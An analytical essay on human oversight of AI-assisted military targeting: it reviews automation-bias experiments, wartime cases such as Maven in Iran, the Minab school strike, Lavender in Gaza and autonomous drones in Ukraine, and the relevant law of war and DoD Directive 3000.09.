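In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) cite work from 2001 on ice forming on aircraft, and from 2007 on a simulated command post, as evidence that aids for urgent decisions can reduce errors. They also summarise two newer experiments with real deadlines. In one, participants had 9 or 4.5 seconds to screen X-rays of luggage. The shorter limit hurt their performance with or without an aid, and they agreed with many of the aid's wrong recommendations. In the other, participants assigned uncrewed vehicles to missions and caught fewer of the software's errors when they had 12 seconds than when they had 25.

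*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a medical study, suggests the same. It tested 28 people who assessed pathology images with AI advice. Under time pressure, a score for how much they relied on the advice rose from 0.48 to 0.54, a modest but statistically significant increase.

Relying more on a machine when hurried can be sensible, because a hurried person's judgement gets worse. Hua and colleagues had 129 adults compare pairs of faces shown for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants answered, saw the result from facial-recognition software that was right 92.3% of the time, and could then change their answer. They changed it in 17.7% of trials after seeing the faces for two seconds and in 14.8% after ten, and the software improved their accuracy most in the two-second trials. They did not accept significantly more of the software's errors when they had less time, but it made only two errors at each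 viewing time, too few to rule out such an effect.

When the software was wrong, people who had been guessing switched to its answer 33% of the time, compared with 6.7% for those who had felt sure.

Difficult work has a similar effect to haste. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* found that people asked for help more often on difficult tasks and were more influenced by it, so an unreliable aid could make them perform worse. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, a study of undersea threat detection, found that operators became more confident in their false alarms when they were tired. Automatic cues did not improve their performance while they were alert, but detection with the cues did not decline as they tired.

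A tool's good record can also make people check it less. A 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues quote found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Suppose a targeting tool is wrong once in 200 recommendations. An officer who spends 72 seconds on each will review 200 in a four-hour shift, about one of them wrong. The tool may still be safer than a less accurate one, but she will find it hard to catch the error that remains.

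### West Point cadets and the public

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues tested how 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, responded to wrong advice. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same experiment in 2022. Everyone in the public sample was 25 or younger and had attended university.

Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile by comparing its wing taper, wing tips and tail with a guide. After five untimed practice rounds with feedback, they had ten rounds with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds, and with parts of the aircraft obscured. They gave an answer, received advice in about eight rounds in nine, and could then change their answer. The adviser was described as an AI or a human analyst, and as extensively tested or still in training. Its advice was right or wrong at random.

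The researchers looked for automation bias in the five easier rounds, where people could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. Cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of the easier rounds with AI advice, and the public in 9.0%, counting rounds in which the AI was right. For rounds with wrong advice only, the rates estimated with a statistical model were 8.3% for cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for the public (15.0% to 21.3%).

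Cadets also changed their answers more often when told that their adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% of cases) than when told it was still in training (4.6%). Whether the adviser was human or AI made no significant difference. Relying more on a tested adviser is sensible if the tests resemble the task, but the tests of the Air Force's missile-recognition program did not.

Kahn and colleagues report nearly equal algorithm aversion in the two groups, 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the public. Those figures probably overstate distrust, because the researchers appear to have counted as aversion every easy round in which the AI was right and the person did not switch answers. Since the AI was right in about half the rounds, 44.4% of all rounds means that cadets kept their first answer in almost nine out of ten rounds in which the AI was right. They had scored 77% in practice, so many must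 already have given the answer that the AI then recommended. The researchers acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust from confidence in a first answer.

The comparison of automation bias also has weaknesses. The public scored 52% in practice, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. A gap remained after the model adjusted for practice scores, so skill is unlikely to explain all of it. But the groups also differed in nationality and sex, and AI became far more familiar between 2022 and 2025. Kahn and colleagues think that military and AI training helped the cadets, which is plausible, but they did not compare cadets before and after training.

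The public sample came from Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), a study of 9,000 adults. It found a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate what they know. People with a little knowledge of AI were prone to over-rely on it, and those with more knowledge were better at judging it. Only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly, compared with 33 of the 236 cadets, so the study included few people with much technical knowledge. It also compared different people at one time, so it doesn't prove that teaching someone about AI will improve their judgement.

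### Soldiers who doubted or ignored the machine

In the largest of these military experiments, participants were reluctant to follow AI. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) describes two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real targeting system's interface, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants approved strikes more readily when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from software. The gap was widest when a strike threatened heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants got more detailed information. He reports no evidence of automation bias.

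That seriously challenges the idea that soldiers simply obey a computer, but people can trust software less than a colleague and still trust it too much. Suppose officers approve 80% of recommendations from colleagues and 70% of those from software, and half of the recommendations from each are wrong. The officers are more sceptical of the software, yet they approve at least 40% of its wrong recommendations. University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes the research as an experimental survey with simulated decisions. Shereshevsky reports comparisons between sources of intelligence, not between time limits, and calls the work "a single study with clear limitations".

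Giving people more information doesn't necessarily improve their decisions, because it may make them readier to approve bad strikes as well as good ones. *Transparent systems, opaque results* tested software that recommended manoeuvres and was sometimes wrong. People who used a more transparent version followed its wrong advice 60.6% of the time, compared with 51.3% for those who used a less transparent one. The difference was not statistically significant, but there was no sign that transparency helped people spot errors.

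In one experiment, Australian officer cadets mostly ignored simulated AI labels when deciding whether to shoot. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues asked 81 cadets to act as gunners for a remote-controlled weapon protecting a patrol. In clips of about 20 seconds, a stranger appeared carrying an object such as a rifle or a camera, and the cadets could shoot only if they positively identified hostile intent. Some clips had correct labels that imitated AI software, some had wrong ones and some had none. The labels made no significant difference to how often the cadets decided correctly.

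The researchers had warned the cadets that labels could be wrong, which may have led some to ignore the labels altogether. The cadets could also see the stranger themselves, whereas the Patriot crew had only a symbol on a screen.

Familiarity with an adviser did not stop cadets from being influenced by it. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 62 American cadets worked for three months with either a humanoid robot or a human adviser, then chose how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imagined war. When the adviser recommended the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing all the civilians, 30 of the 62 changed their answers. The share was almost the same for robot and human advisers. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed again. The study had no group without advice, so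 some cadets might have changed their answers simply because they were asked again.

### Strike decisions in four seconds

Salatino and colleagues set much shorter deadlines. Thirty-six cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels played drone operators and had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide whether to attack. They saw information about enemies, civilians, allied troops and buildings, sometimes with an AI recommendation. If they ran out of time, the next case began.

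Overall, participants attacked in 96% of cases that clearly justified it, 60% of morally difficult cases and 2% of cases that clearly didn't justify it. Salatino and colleagues reported a significant effect on the rate of attack only for the kind of case, not for the deadline or the AI.

The AI and the shorter deadline did make participants feel less responsible. On a scale from −100 to 100, they rated their responsibility at 75 without AI and 69 with it, and at 73 with 15 seconds to think and 71 with 4. The researchers think the deadline's effect supports the idea that time pressure may cause over-reliance on machines. This is weak support, because people with only four seconds to think might feel less responsible even if they didn't follow the machine more often.

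A related preprint, *Split-Second Decisions*, tested reliance more directly. Cadets and officers again played drone operators, and the AI's advice was sometimes obviously wrong. They made more wrong and morally questionable choices when the AI recommended them, but time pressure did not increase this effect. This may be because people can see an obvious error at a glance, even under a deadline. Subtle errors like the ones in DASH 2's plans take longer to find.

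Difficult moral cases are also hard to score. Officers who assessed the hardest scenarios in *Split-Second Decisions* beforehand chose to attack only 20% of the time, according to the preprint's supplement. The researchers had selected scenarios in which at least one officer would attack. If experienced officers disagree about the right answer, an experiment can't simply count the participants' mistakes. It can count them in clear cases, but those are the easiest to judge in four seconds.

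### Does supervision become mere approval?

Some critics claim that human supervision of AI becomes a formality in combat. That is almost certain when people have 3.6 seconds per decision, whatever they think of machines, because nobody can examine the evidence in that time. When they have a minute or more, it depends on how they behave, and the evidence on that is mixed.

In the luggage, vehicle, face-matching and drone experiments, people accepted wrong advice, but they did not accept everything. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, participants followed 75.3% of the right recommendations and 56.6% of the wrong ones. They were poor at telling the two apart, but their review had some effect. The Israeli and Australian results also count against the claim that human review is only a formality, since people there often resisted or ignored the software.

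However, the military experiments may make people look more careful than they would be in war. At West Point, half of the advice was wrong, and the Australians were told beforehand that labels might mislead them. Armed forces would field a tool that had done well in tests and was usually right, and people check such a tool less. No study described here tested officers who were under fire, short of sleep for days and limited to 72 seconds per target.

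The evidence from war consists of single cases, such as the loss of the Tornado, and disputed reports. Reporters have described approvals in Gaza that took about 20 seconds, but Kahn and colleagues think this account is probably wrong.

Shereshevsky objects that scholars often repeat, without evidence, the claim that people rubber-stamp the targets AI systems suggest. He is right to ask for experiments, but the lack of evidence does not show that supervision works. He worries more about the number of targets. In his illustration, a traditional staff finds 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system finds 50 in a day. Three officers working in shifts could examine each of those 50 for 20 minutes in under 17 hours. Even if they judged every target carefully, the force could attack more than 18,000 targets in a year instead of 100. Shereshevsky says that this concern about scale rests on theory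 rather than data.

### People alone, machines alone, and both together

Defenders of AI reply, with good evidence, that people make many mistakes without it. Hurried battle managers produced valid plans only 48% of the time in DASH 3. In the Australian experiment, the model's estimates for the clearer video, read in the usual way, imply that cadets decided correctly about 93% of the time when the stranger had a rifle but only about 29% when he had a camera. If so, they shot most of the people with cameras. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues found that recommendations helped people manage simulated uncrewed vehicles faster and more accurately.

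Accuracy is a reason to use a machine only if people do better with it than without it, and a reason to require human approval only if the person and machine together do better than the machine alone. The face-matching experiment made both comparisons. People were right 65.3% of the time alone and 78.9% with the software, while the software alone was right 92.3% of the time. The software made people much more accurate, but they still did worse than the software alone because they missed some of its errors and overturned many of its correct answers.

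A short formula shows how this happens. Let p again be the chance that the machine is wrong and q the share of its errors that a review catches, and let r be the share of its right recommendations that the reviewer rejects. If there are only two possible answers, the joint error rate is

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)r

The first part is the machine's errors the reviewer misses, and the second is the errors the reviewer adds. Review reduces the total only if p·q is greater than (1 − p)·r. The facial-recognition software was right 12 times out of 13, so reviewers could improve on its accuracy only if they were more than 12 times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one.

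Participants in *Transparent systems, opaque results* rejected 43.4% of the wrong advice and 24.7% of the right advice. At those rates, human review would reduce the number of errors only if the machine were wrong more than 36% of the time. But if striking a wrong target does ten times as much harm as missing a right one, review would reduce total harm once the machine was wrong more than about 5% of the time. Counting all errors equally can therefore make human review look useless when it is preventing the most harmful ones.

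To settle the dispute for a particular weapon or planning tool, experimenters would need to measure the error rates of serving officers alone, the machine alone, and officers using the machine, on the same cases and with the same fixed time limit. Officers would judge some cases alone and others with the machine, and the machine would judge all of them alone. Without a common limit, officers using the machine might seem more accurate only because they took longer. The experimenters should count wrong strikes and missed targets separately, and treat a late answer as a missed target. They could run the test at 4 seconds, 72 seconds and 20 minutes, using a tool that is usually right but makes some errors that are hard to spot.

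If the pair beat both the person and the machine at 72 seconds but not at 4, human review would improve decisions only at the slower pace. If the pair beat the person but lost to the machine at every time limit, the case for human approval would have to rest on something other than the error rate, such as accountability or rare situations the test left out.

A poor result for one method of review might not apply to another. Hua and colleagues cite studies in which people and software judged faces independently and a formula combined their answers. The combined answers were more accurate than those of either alone, perhaps because people and software tend to make different mistakes. This method still takes time, since people need several seconds to judge each pair of faces.

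## What has wartime use shown?

In Iran, Gaza and Ukraine, armed forces have used AI against real enemies with civilians nearby. In some ways these wars are better evidence than any experiment, because volunteers in a laboratory know that nobody will die if they choose badly. But most of what the public knows about this wartime use comes from officials, unnamed sources and people who build the weapons, and outsiders have been able to check little of it.

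### A thousand targets in a day

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began bombing Iran. The Pentagon called its campaign Operation Epic Fury. U.S. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, claimed its forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) says more cautiously that the United States "reportedly selected" more than 1,000 targets, ten times as many as staff could process before they had Maven. Forces don't always strike the targets they select, and neither account includes a list that outsiders could check.

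There is better evidence that Maven took part. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that senior US officials said the Pentagon relied on it to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons. Just Security reports that the Pentagon's chief AI officer gave a sworn statement in June for a lawsuit against Elon Musk's company xAI. The officer declared that xAI's chatbot Grok had contributed to work in Maven that sent "over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours". Officials have more reason to be careful under oath than in a press release, but the statement doesn't establish how many of the targets were the right ones.

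Adm. Brad Cooper, who set up the Navy's Task Force 59 and now heads Central Command, confirmed in March that his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift data in seconds (Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026) quotes the message). He also stressed that people always make the final decision on targets (The Truth International's *US confirms AI tools used in Iran war as probe targets*), but he did not say how long they took to make it.

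A rate of 1,000 targets a day means an average of one every 86 seconds. If several teams work at once, each can spend much longer than that examining a target. For example, 1,000 reviews of 30 minutes each take 500 hours, which about 21 teams working around the clock could complete in a day.

Planners can also do much of the work before a war starts. If they had reviewed ten targets a day for the previous 100 days, three analysts working eight hours a day could have spent more than two hours on each of the 1,000 targets. But reviewers may have had much less than 86 seconds for a launcher that turned up unexpectedly on the first morning. The published accounts don't give the number of reviewers or the share of targets prepared in advance.

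If the two American figures cover the same strikes, the first 1,000 targets took a day and the next 1,000 took three days, or about one every four minutes. Strikes would be expected to slow like this if forces began with a prepared list and then had to find new targets. But the sworn statement may cover only strikes in which Grok played some part, in which case the two figures can't be compared.

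Preparing targets early gives people time to check them, but the facts can change before the strike. That seems to have happened in Minab, a town in southern Iran.

### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school. The school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and its building had once been inside the base. *El mortal ataque a una escuela en Irán ensombrece el impulso*, an article posted by Argentina's defence university (UNDEF), cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images that show a wall separating the school from the base appearing some time between 2013 and 2016. By 2026 the school had its own website and was active on social media.

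The number of dead is disputed. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that the prosecutor in Minab gave a final count of 156 in April: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a teacher's unborn child, a bus driver and a technician from a nearby clinic. *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, gives more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults, according to the American broadcaster KEYT. Early reports described a girls' school, but the prosecutor counted 73 boys and 47 girls among the dead pupils.

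American responsibility is well supported, although the government had not accepted it by October. President Trump first suggested that another country was to blame, but within two weeks The New York Times reported that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States at fault, probably because of outdated targeting data. An American official and a person familiar with the targeting told The Washington Post (2026) that the initial inquiry pointed to the US military. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued that using such old intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

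The official findings are still secret. Investigators gave them to Central Command in April, but an official told KEYT that the command then needed to look further because the failures "went back years". In May a congressman asked Cooper to acknowledge the mistake. Cooper declined, saying the investigation was continuing and the nearby missile base made the case "more complex than the average strike" (Turan, 2026, *US lawmaker presses CENTCOM chief on deadly Iran school strike*). By July, more than 120 days after the attack, the government had published no formal findings (Associated Press, 2026). In October, according to The Straits Times, senior Pentagon officials intended to hold the report back until after the November midterm elections at the earliest. The Pentagon said only that the investigation was ongoing.

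### Did AI cause the strike?

Nobody has publicly proved that AI helped select the school. The best evidence that it played some role is Bloomberg's report that Pentagon investigators found that flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and over-reliance on AI contributed to the strike. According to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), an article in a partisan newsletter, the information came from officials involved in the unreleased review. The article's headline goes too far, since the Pentagon has not publicly blamed AI for anything in Minab.

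*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) had reported the opposite in March, citing former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because people are responsible for relying too much on software. If officers let software replace a check that analysts used to make by hand, the officers were at fault, but the software was still part of the cause.

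Someone may even have known that the building was a school. The Decoder, drawing on the Los Angeles Times and Bloomberg, reports that the military missed a note identifying it as one, and describes faulty target databases at the Defense Intelligence Agency. The agency did not directly address the faults but said its analysts' work was thorough. Just Security adds that, according to the latest accounts, commanders bypassed warnings that the intelligence was old. If these reports are right, the failure resembles the one on the *Vincennes*, where the airliner's correct height was on a console that the senior air-defence officer didn't check. More time to study the target would have helped an officer only if the note or the warning reached her.

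Critics of Maven also point to its accuracy. According to 2024 Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times, it identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30% in bad conditions. Just Security describes these as results for tanks in early tests, with the worst score in snow. These results justify caution about software that searches images, but they don't explain Minab, where the record had the building's location right but was wrong about what the building was.

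Software that uses an outdated record will repeat its error, but so will a person. Lawfare therefore argues that the real problem is not whether AI was in the kill chain, and groups the strike with one in Afghanistan in August 2021, when Americans misidentified and killed ten civilians. The argument is persuasive about where the error began but less so about scale, because a force that can work through a list ten times faster will also reach the outdated entries sooner and have less time to correct them.

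AI could also have helped to save the school. Some targeting experts want software to compare every target with public maps and flag anything odd for a person to examine. A computer could check 1,000 sets of coordinates in seconds, and a school with its own website should be easy to find. Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). But officers may treat a missing flag as proof that a target is safe to strike, even where the maps are incomplete.

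### The September hearing

On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. Its witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* lists the five witnesses, who came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and a university ethics centre. None represented Central Command or Palantir, which makes Maven's software. The witnesses could explain how approval might become a formality, but nobody who knew how long officers had spent on each target in Iran testified.

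In March more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school as a target and, if so, whether a person had verified it. In October more than 70 were still seeking answers about civilian deaths in Iran.

In September three senators also asked inspectors general to examine two reported failures, according to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*. One was Minab, and the other was a mission to intercept an unspecified target. The military called off that mission after AI had allegedly put false information into an intelligence report from Special Operations Command Pacific. If that happened, it would be a rare public example of people stopping an operation after an AI error. The senators did not say whether an analyst found the error while reviewing the report or a crew found it on arrival, a difference that would matter a great deal.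 Gulf News notes that the senators' material does not independently establish either failure.

### Twenty seconds in Gaza

In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that Israel had used a system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission put his article on record. Abraham relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. One said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving it, mostly to make sure the target was a man. The officers also said the army did not require them to examine the intelligence behind Lavender's choices.

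The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorist operatives. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must examine each target independently.

Six people with direct experience are better evidence than one, but they spoke anonymously and from memory, and Abraham published no logs of how long approvals took. The military's reply describes what analysts are required to do, so even if it is accurate, it doesn't refute the officers' account of what they actually did. Kahn and colleagues doubt the 20-second account, but outsiders can't settle the matter without records from the time.

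Unlike the 86-second average in Iran, the 20-second figure is one officer's estimate of how long he himself spent looking at a target. It would be less alarming if a colleague had already studied the same person for an hour, but his colleagues' statements about the underlying intelligence make that less likely.

Abraham's sources also said that Lavender was wrong about 10% of the time. Checking that a target is a man would catch few of these errors, since a male police officer or a man with the same name as a militant would pass. In the earlier formula, q would be close to zero even if the officer checking targets did his job honestly.

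The need to react to an enemy missile would not explain such haste either. An officer who spent 20 seconds approving each of 50 targets would finish in about 17 minutes. Over an eight-hour shift, he could spend almost ten minutes on each. Some targets would move in that time, and the army might lose them. But if the account is accurate, the reviews were short largely because the army wanted to strike so many people and asked for so little checking.

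Israel also used a system called Gospel to recommend targets. Kreps notes that public reporting doesn't make clear what data Gospel uses, and that commanders can't diagnose their own mistakes without reliable logs. She wants every AI-assisted recommendation to include the time, software version and supporting evidence. If the logs also showed when each recommendation was approved, an investigator could quickly compare the officers' account with the military's.

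### Why jamming changes drones in Ukraine

In Ukraine the pressure comes more from the loss of radio contact than from the number of targets. Defenders often put jammers beside the vehicles they are protecting, so the jamming gets stronger as a drone approaches. Radio power falls with the square of distance. If the operator is 10 kilometres from the drone and a jammer of equal power is 500 metres from it, the jammer is 20 times closer and its signal is 400 times stronger when it reaches the drone. A better antenna can make up some of the difference. But the drone also flies low at the end of its attack, where hills and buildings may block the operator's signal completely.

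Jamming can block satellite navigation too, so the drone then needs a camera and an onboard computer to work out where it is. If it loses the link before the operator has found a target, the software has to choose one or the drone can't complete the attack. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that drones in Ukraine are increasingly able to choose their own targets when jamming prevents direct control. Some drones avoid jamming without relying on autonomy by trailing a fibre-optic cable, which a radio jammer can't affect, though the cable limits their range.

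Software that can choose targets may still do so poorly. "Automatic targeting allows us to capture less than half of the targets," Ukrainian developer Matviyuk told Air Force Times, because the targets are camouflaged. Since he has a commercial interest in drones, his doubts are more credible than a sales claim would be. But his figure is an estimate, and it doesn't cover how often the software attacks the wrong thing.

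Kreps also describes how Ukrainian developers sent updates to Delta, Ukraine's battlefield information system, within days while units were fighting, including features that recognise targets automatically. Such quick changes help soldiers keep up with Russian countermeasures, but a test of last month's version may not apply to the one in use.

### Ten drones, and one without an antenna

On 10 June 2026 a report emerged that Ukrainian forces had sent ten "Terminator" drones to find and attack targets with no human in the loop. The claim came from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer. In Homeland Security Newswire's retelling, the drones lost their communications link, and onboard software then identified and attacked targets, reportedly killing Russian soldiers.

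If he is right, the drones worked as autonomous weapon systems. But he builds drones and benefits if people think they are advanced, and the retelling includes no video, wreckage or independent witness. It also leaves out what the operators decided before launch. They might have confined the drones to a trench line they had watched for days, or let them roam over a village. No person would have approved the individual attacks in either case, but the risk to civilians would be very different. Even confirmed Russian deaths would not show that the software could recognise a surrendering soldier.

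In the second case, a Russian drone killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia in July. The wreck contained an Nvidia chip and cameras but apparently no antenna for contact with an operator. Ukrainian air-defence commanders concluded that the drone had guided itself. The New York Times headlined its article about the attack "A Drone Killed Three Ukrainians. It Was Guided Entirely by A.I."

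This case at least has physical evidence, although it comes from one side in the war. The aircraft apparently had no antenna, though an explosion could have destroyed a small one. If it had no radio receiver, it couldn't have taken orders in flight. Somebody could still have loaded the coordinates of a building before launch and used the cameras and chip only to navigate without satellites. In that case a person chose the target, much as with an older cruise missile. Or the software could have searched the city for something that looked like a target and picked the place where the three people died.

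The hardware fits both explanations, and the published summary doesn't rule out either. If investigators recovered the program, they might be able to tell which is correct, for instance by finding stored coordinates or a list of objects the drone could attack. Until then, it is reasonable to conclude from the wreck that the drone was guided without an operator, but the claim that AI chose the victims is a guess.

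### What war adds, and what it hides

A real enemy attacks in ways that exercise planners may not foresee or allow. On 1 March 2026 an Iranian drone hit an American command post at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait and killed six soldiers. Army investigators called the wider assault the most intense sustained air attack on US forces since the Second World War, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike after criticism*. The defenders intercepted most of the incoming weapons but did not detect this drone. CBS doesn't mention any role for AI, but faster decisions would not have helped against an undetected drone, just as they would not have helped the frigate that drone boats "sank" at REPMUS.

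War also involves civilians whose circumstances do not match the database. A planner who put a mock school on a firing range would probably mark it as a school on the answer sheet, whereas in Minab the old record was itself misleading. Fatigue is another difference, though the accounts from these three wars contain no measurements of how well tired officers reviewed targets. Kreps warned before the Iran war that exercises may overstate a system's readiness if they lack the stress and unpredictability of a real opponent. Minab and Port Shuaiba both support her warning, whatever part AI played in them.

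But the war was fought only with Maven, so nobody can tell whether a slower staff would have found the note about the school or used the same database and hit the school a week later. Error rates can also mislead. If Minab had been the only wrongful strike among the first 1,000, the error rate would have been 0.1%, far lower than in any of the experiments, and more than 150 people would still have died. The number of wrongful strikes is unknown, and other civilian deaths were reported later.

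As with the Navy's drone boats, good news came out sooner than bad. Cooper praised his AI tools in a public video less than two weeks into the war, while the findings on Minab were still unpublished more than seven months after the strike. Some secrecy protects soldiers, but it is hard to see how an enemy could exploit knowing how many minutes someone spent checking a school.

Propaganda distorts the rest of the evidence, because governments at war have reasons to exaggerate the other side's crimes and deny their own, and developers have reasons to advertise. The most useful claims are those that others can check against evidence, such as the wall in the satellite images of Minab or the chip in the Zaporizhzhia wreck.

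A military could partly make up for the missing comparison without publishing its methods. It could pick 100 of the first day's targets at random and give independent analysts everything on file at the time of the strikes except the software's recommendations. If the analysts rejected five, that would suggest that about 50 of the day's 1,000 targets were doubtful.

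## What do the rules require, and how are they changing?

Whether a doubtful strike is also unlawful depends largely on what its planners knew and could have checked in time. The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, imposes three duties that matter most for fast targeting. Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) summarises them. Additional Protocol I, added to the Geneva Conventions in 1977, sets out these duties most fully. The United States never ratified the Protocol but accepts these basic duties as binding customary law.

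### Three duties and the clock

Distinction means an attacker may aim only at fighters and military objects. Under the Protocol, an attacker who doubts whether someone is a civilian must presume that he is. The law sets no numerical threshold for doubt, but the presumption still applies when time is running out. An officer with ten seconds to decide has the same duty as one with an hour, though she has less chance of resolving the doubt.

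Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the direct military advantage. Software can estimate how many people are in a building, but someone still has to decide whether six likely deaths are excessive for destroying one launcher, and the law gives no formula for deciding. The law also applies the test to each attack separately. If a force expects each strike to kill two civilians, and each target is important enough to make the strike lawful, it expects 200 deaths from 100 strikes and 2,000 from 1,000, possibly without breaking the rule. It is therefore hard to address Shereshevsky's worry about the number of targets with this rule alone.

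Time matters most for the rule on precautions, which requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones. A ship's crew with 90 seconds can't telephone the coastguard about a missile track, but planners who prepare a target list weeks ahead can look up each address. The school in Minab therefore raises a harder legal question than a mistake made under missile attack would.

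A commander who chooses to have her staff process 1,000 targets in a day, when nothing forces her to strike that many, has a weak case for saying that the number made checks unfeasible. Better software can also make the duty to check targets more demanding, because it is difficult to claim that nobody had time to check a whole list against public maps once a program can do it in seconds.

The Protocol also requires people to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. They can't do that after launching a weapon that has no radio link, so they have to foresee more before the launch. They can make this easier by limiting the area the weapon searches and how long it can search.

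These duties bind the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks, and the states they serve, whatever tool they use. If a machine's error excused them, commanders could avoid responsibility by using software. But not every error leads to punishment, because the law judges a commander on the information reasonably available at the time. If she attacks a bus because a well-tested program labeled it a troop carrier, and she had no reason to doubt the label, she may have broken no rule. If she knew the program often made this mistake in snow and used it in a snowstorm anyway, her decision would be much harder to defend. The UN human rights office has raised concerns about accountability for autonomous weapons. Secrecy about error rates makes accountability harder, because outsiders can't tell what a commander ought to have known.

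### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The United States also has its own rules, set out in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The current version, issued in January 2023, replaced one first issued in 2012. The directive counts a weapon as autonomous if it chooses and attacks its own targets, even if a human "on the loop" can override it.

The directive requires a design that lets commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human in the loop, though many people believe it does, and the phrase is not among its rules. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, made the same correction about the 2012 version and added that it did not ban autonomous weapons either.

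Suppose scouts have watched a stretch of desert for two days and seen only enemy tanks. A commander sends a drone to attack tanks there for the next 30 minutes, and nobody approves the individual strikes. She has used her judgement to choose the place, the time and the kind of target, and the Pentagon could reasonably call that appropriate. It would be much harder to call it appropriate if she sent the same drone over a town.

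Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) notes that "appropriate levels" has no formal or agreed definition. American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that this was deliberate, because the right level depends on the situation. That is a reasonable argument, since a rule strict enough for bombing a depot would leave a ship defenceless against missiles. But such a flexible standard is also hard to break, because the department that uses the weapons decides what is appropriate.

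The directive also requires a weapon to complete its attack within the time and area its users intended, and otherwise to break off or ask for more instructions. So the drone in the desert could carry on if jamming cut its link after ten minutes, but it would have to stop after 30 minutes. The controls must also make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system performs. The officer who set his Patriot launchers to "ready" in 2003 needed that information, because he apparently didn't realise that they would fire.

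Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use in operations. The Pentagon's policy chief and the second-highest military officer take part both times. The research chief joins them for the first review and the acquisition chief for the second. They must verify, among other things, that testers have tried the weapon under realistic conditions, including possible enemy countermeasures. Exercises and experiments do not count as operational use, so a unit can try out an early prototype before any of these officials has approved it.

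The directive exempts several kinds of weapon from this review and leaves some things out altogether. The examples below are illustrations:

| Example | How the directive treats it | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| A drone homes in on a vehicle that an operator picked | Semi-autonomous weapon | No |
| A ship's gun fires by itself at incoming missiles while the crew watches | Supervised defence against a fast or massed attack | No |
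| The same gun protects an uncrewed boat, with a remote supervisor | Supervised defence of an uncrewed vessel | No |
| A drone jams any enemy radar it finds | Non-lethal force against equipment | No |
| A drone searches an area and bombs any tank it finds | Autonomous weapon | Yes, twice |
| A computer virus, a landmine or an unarmed scout drone | Outside the directive | No |

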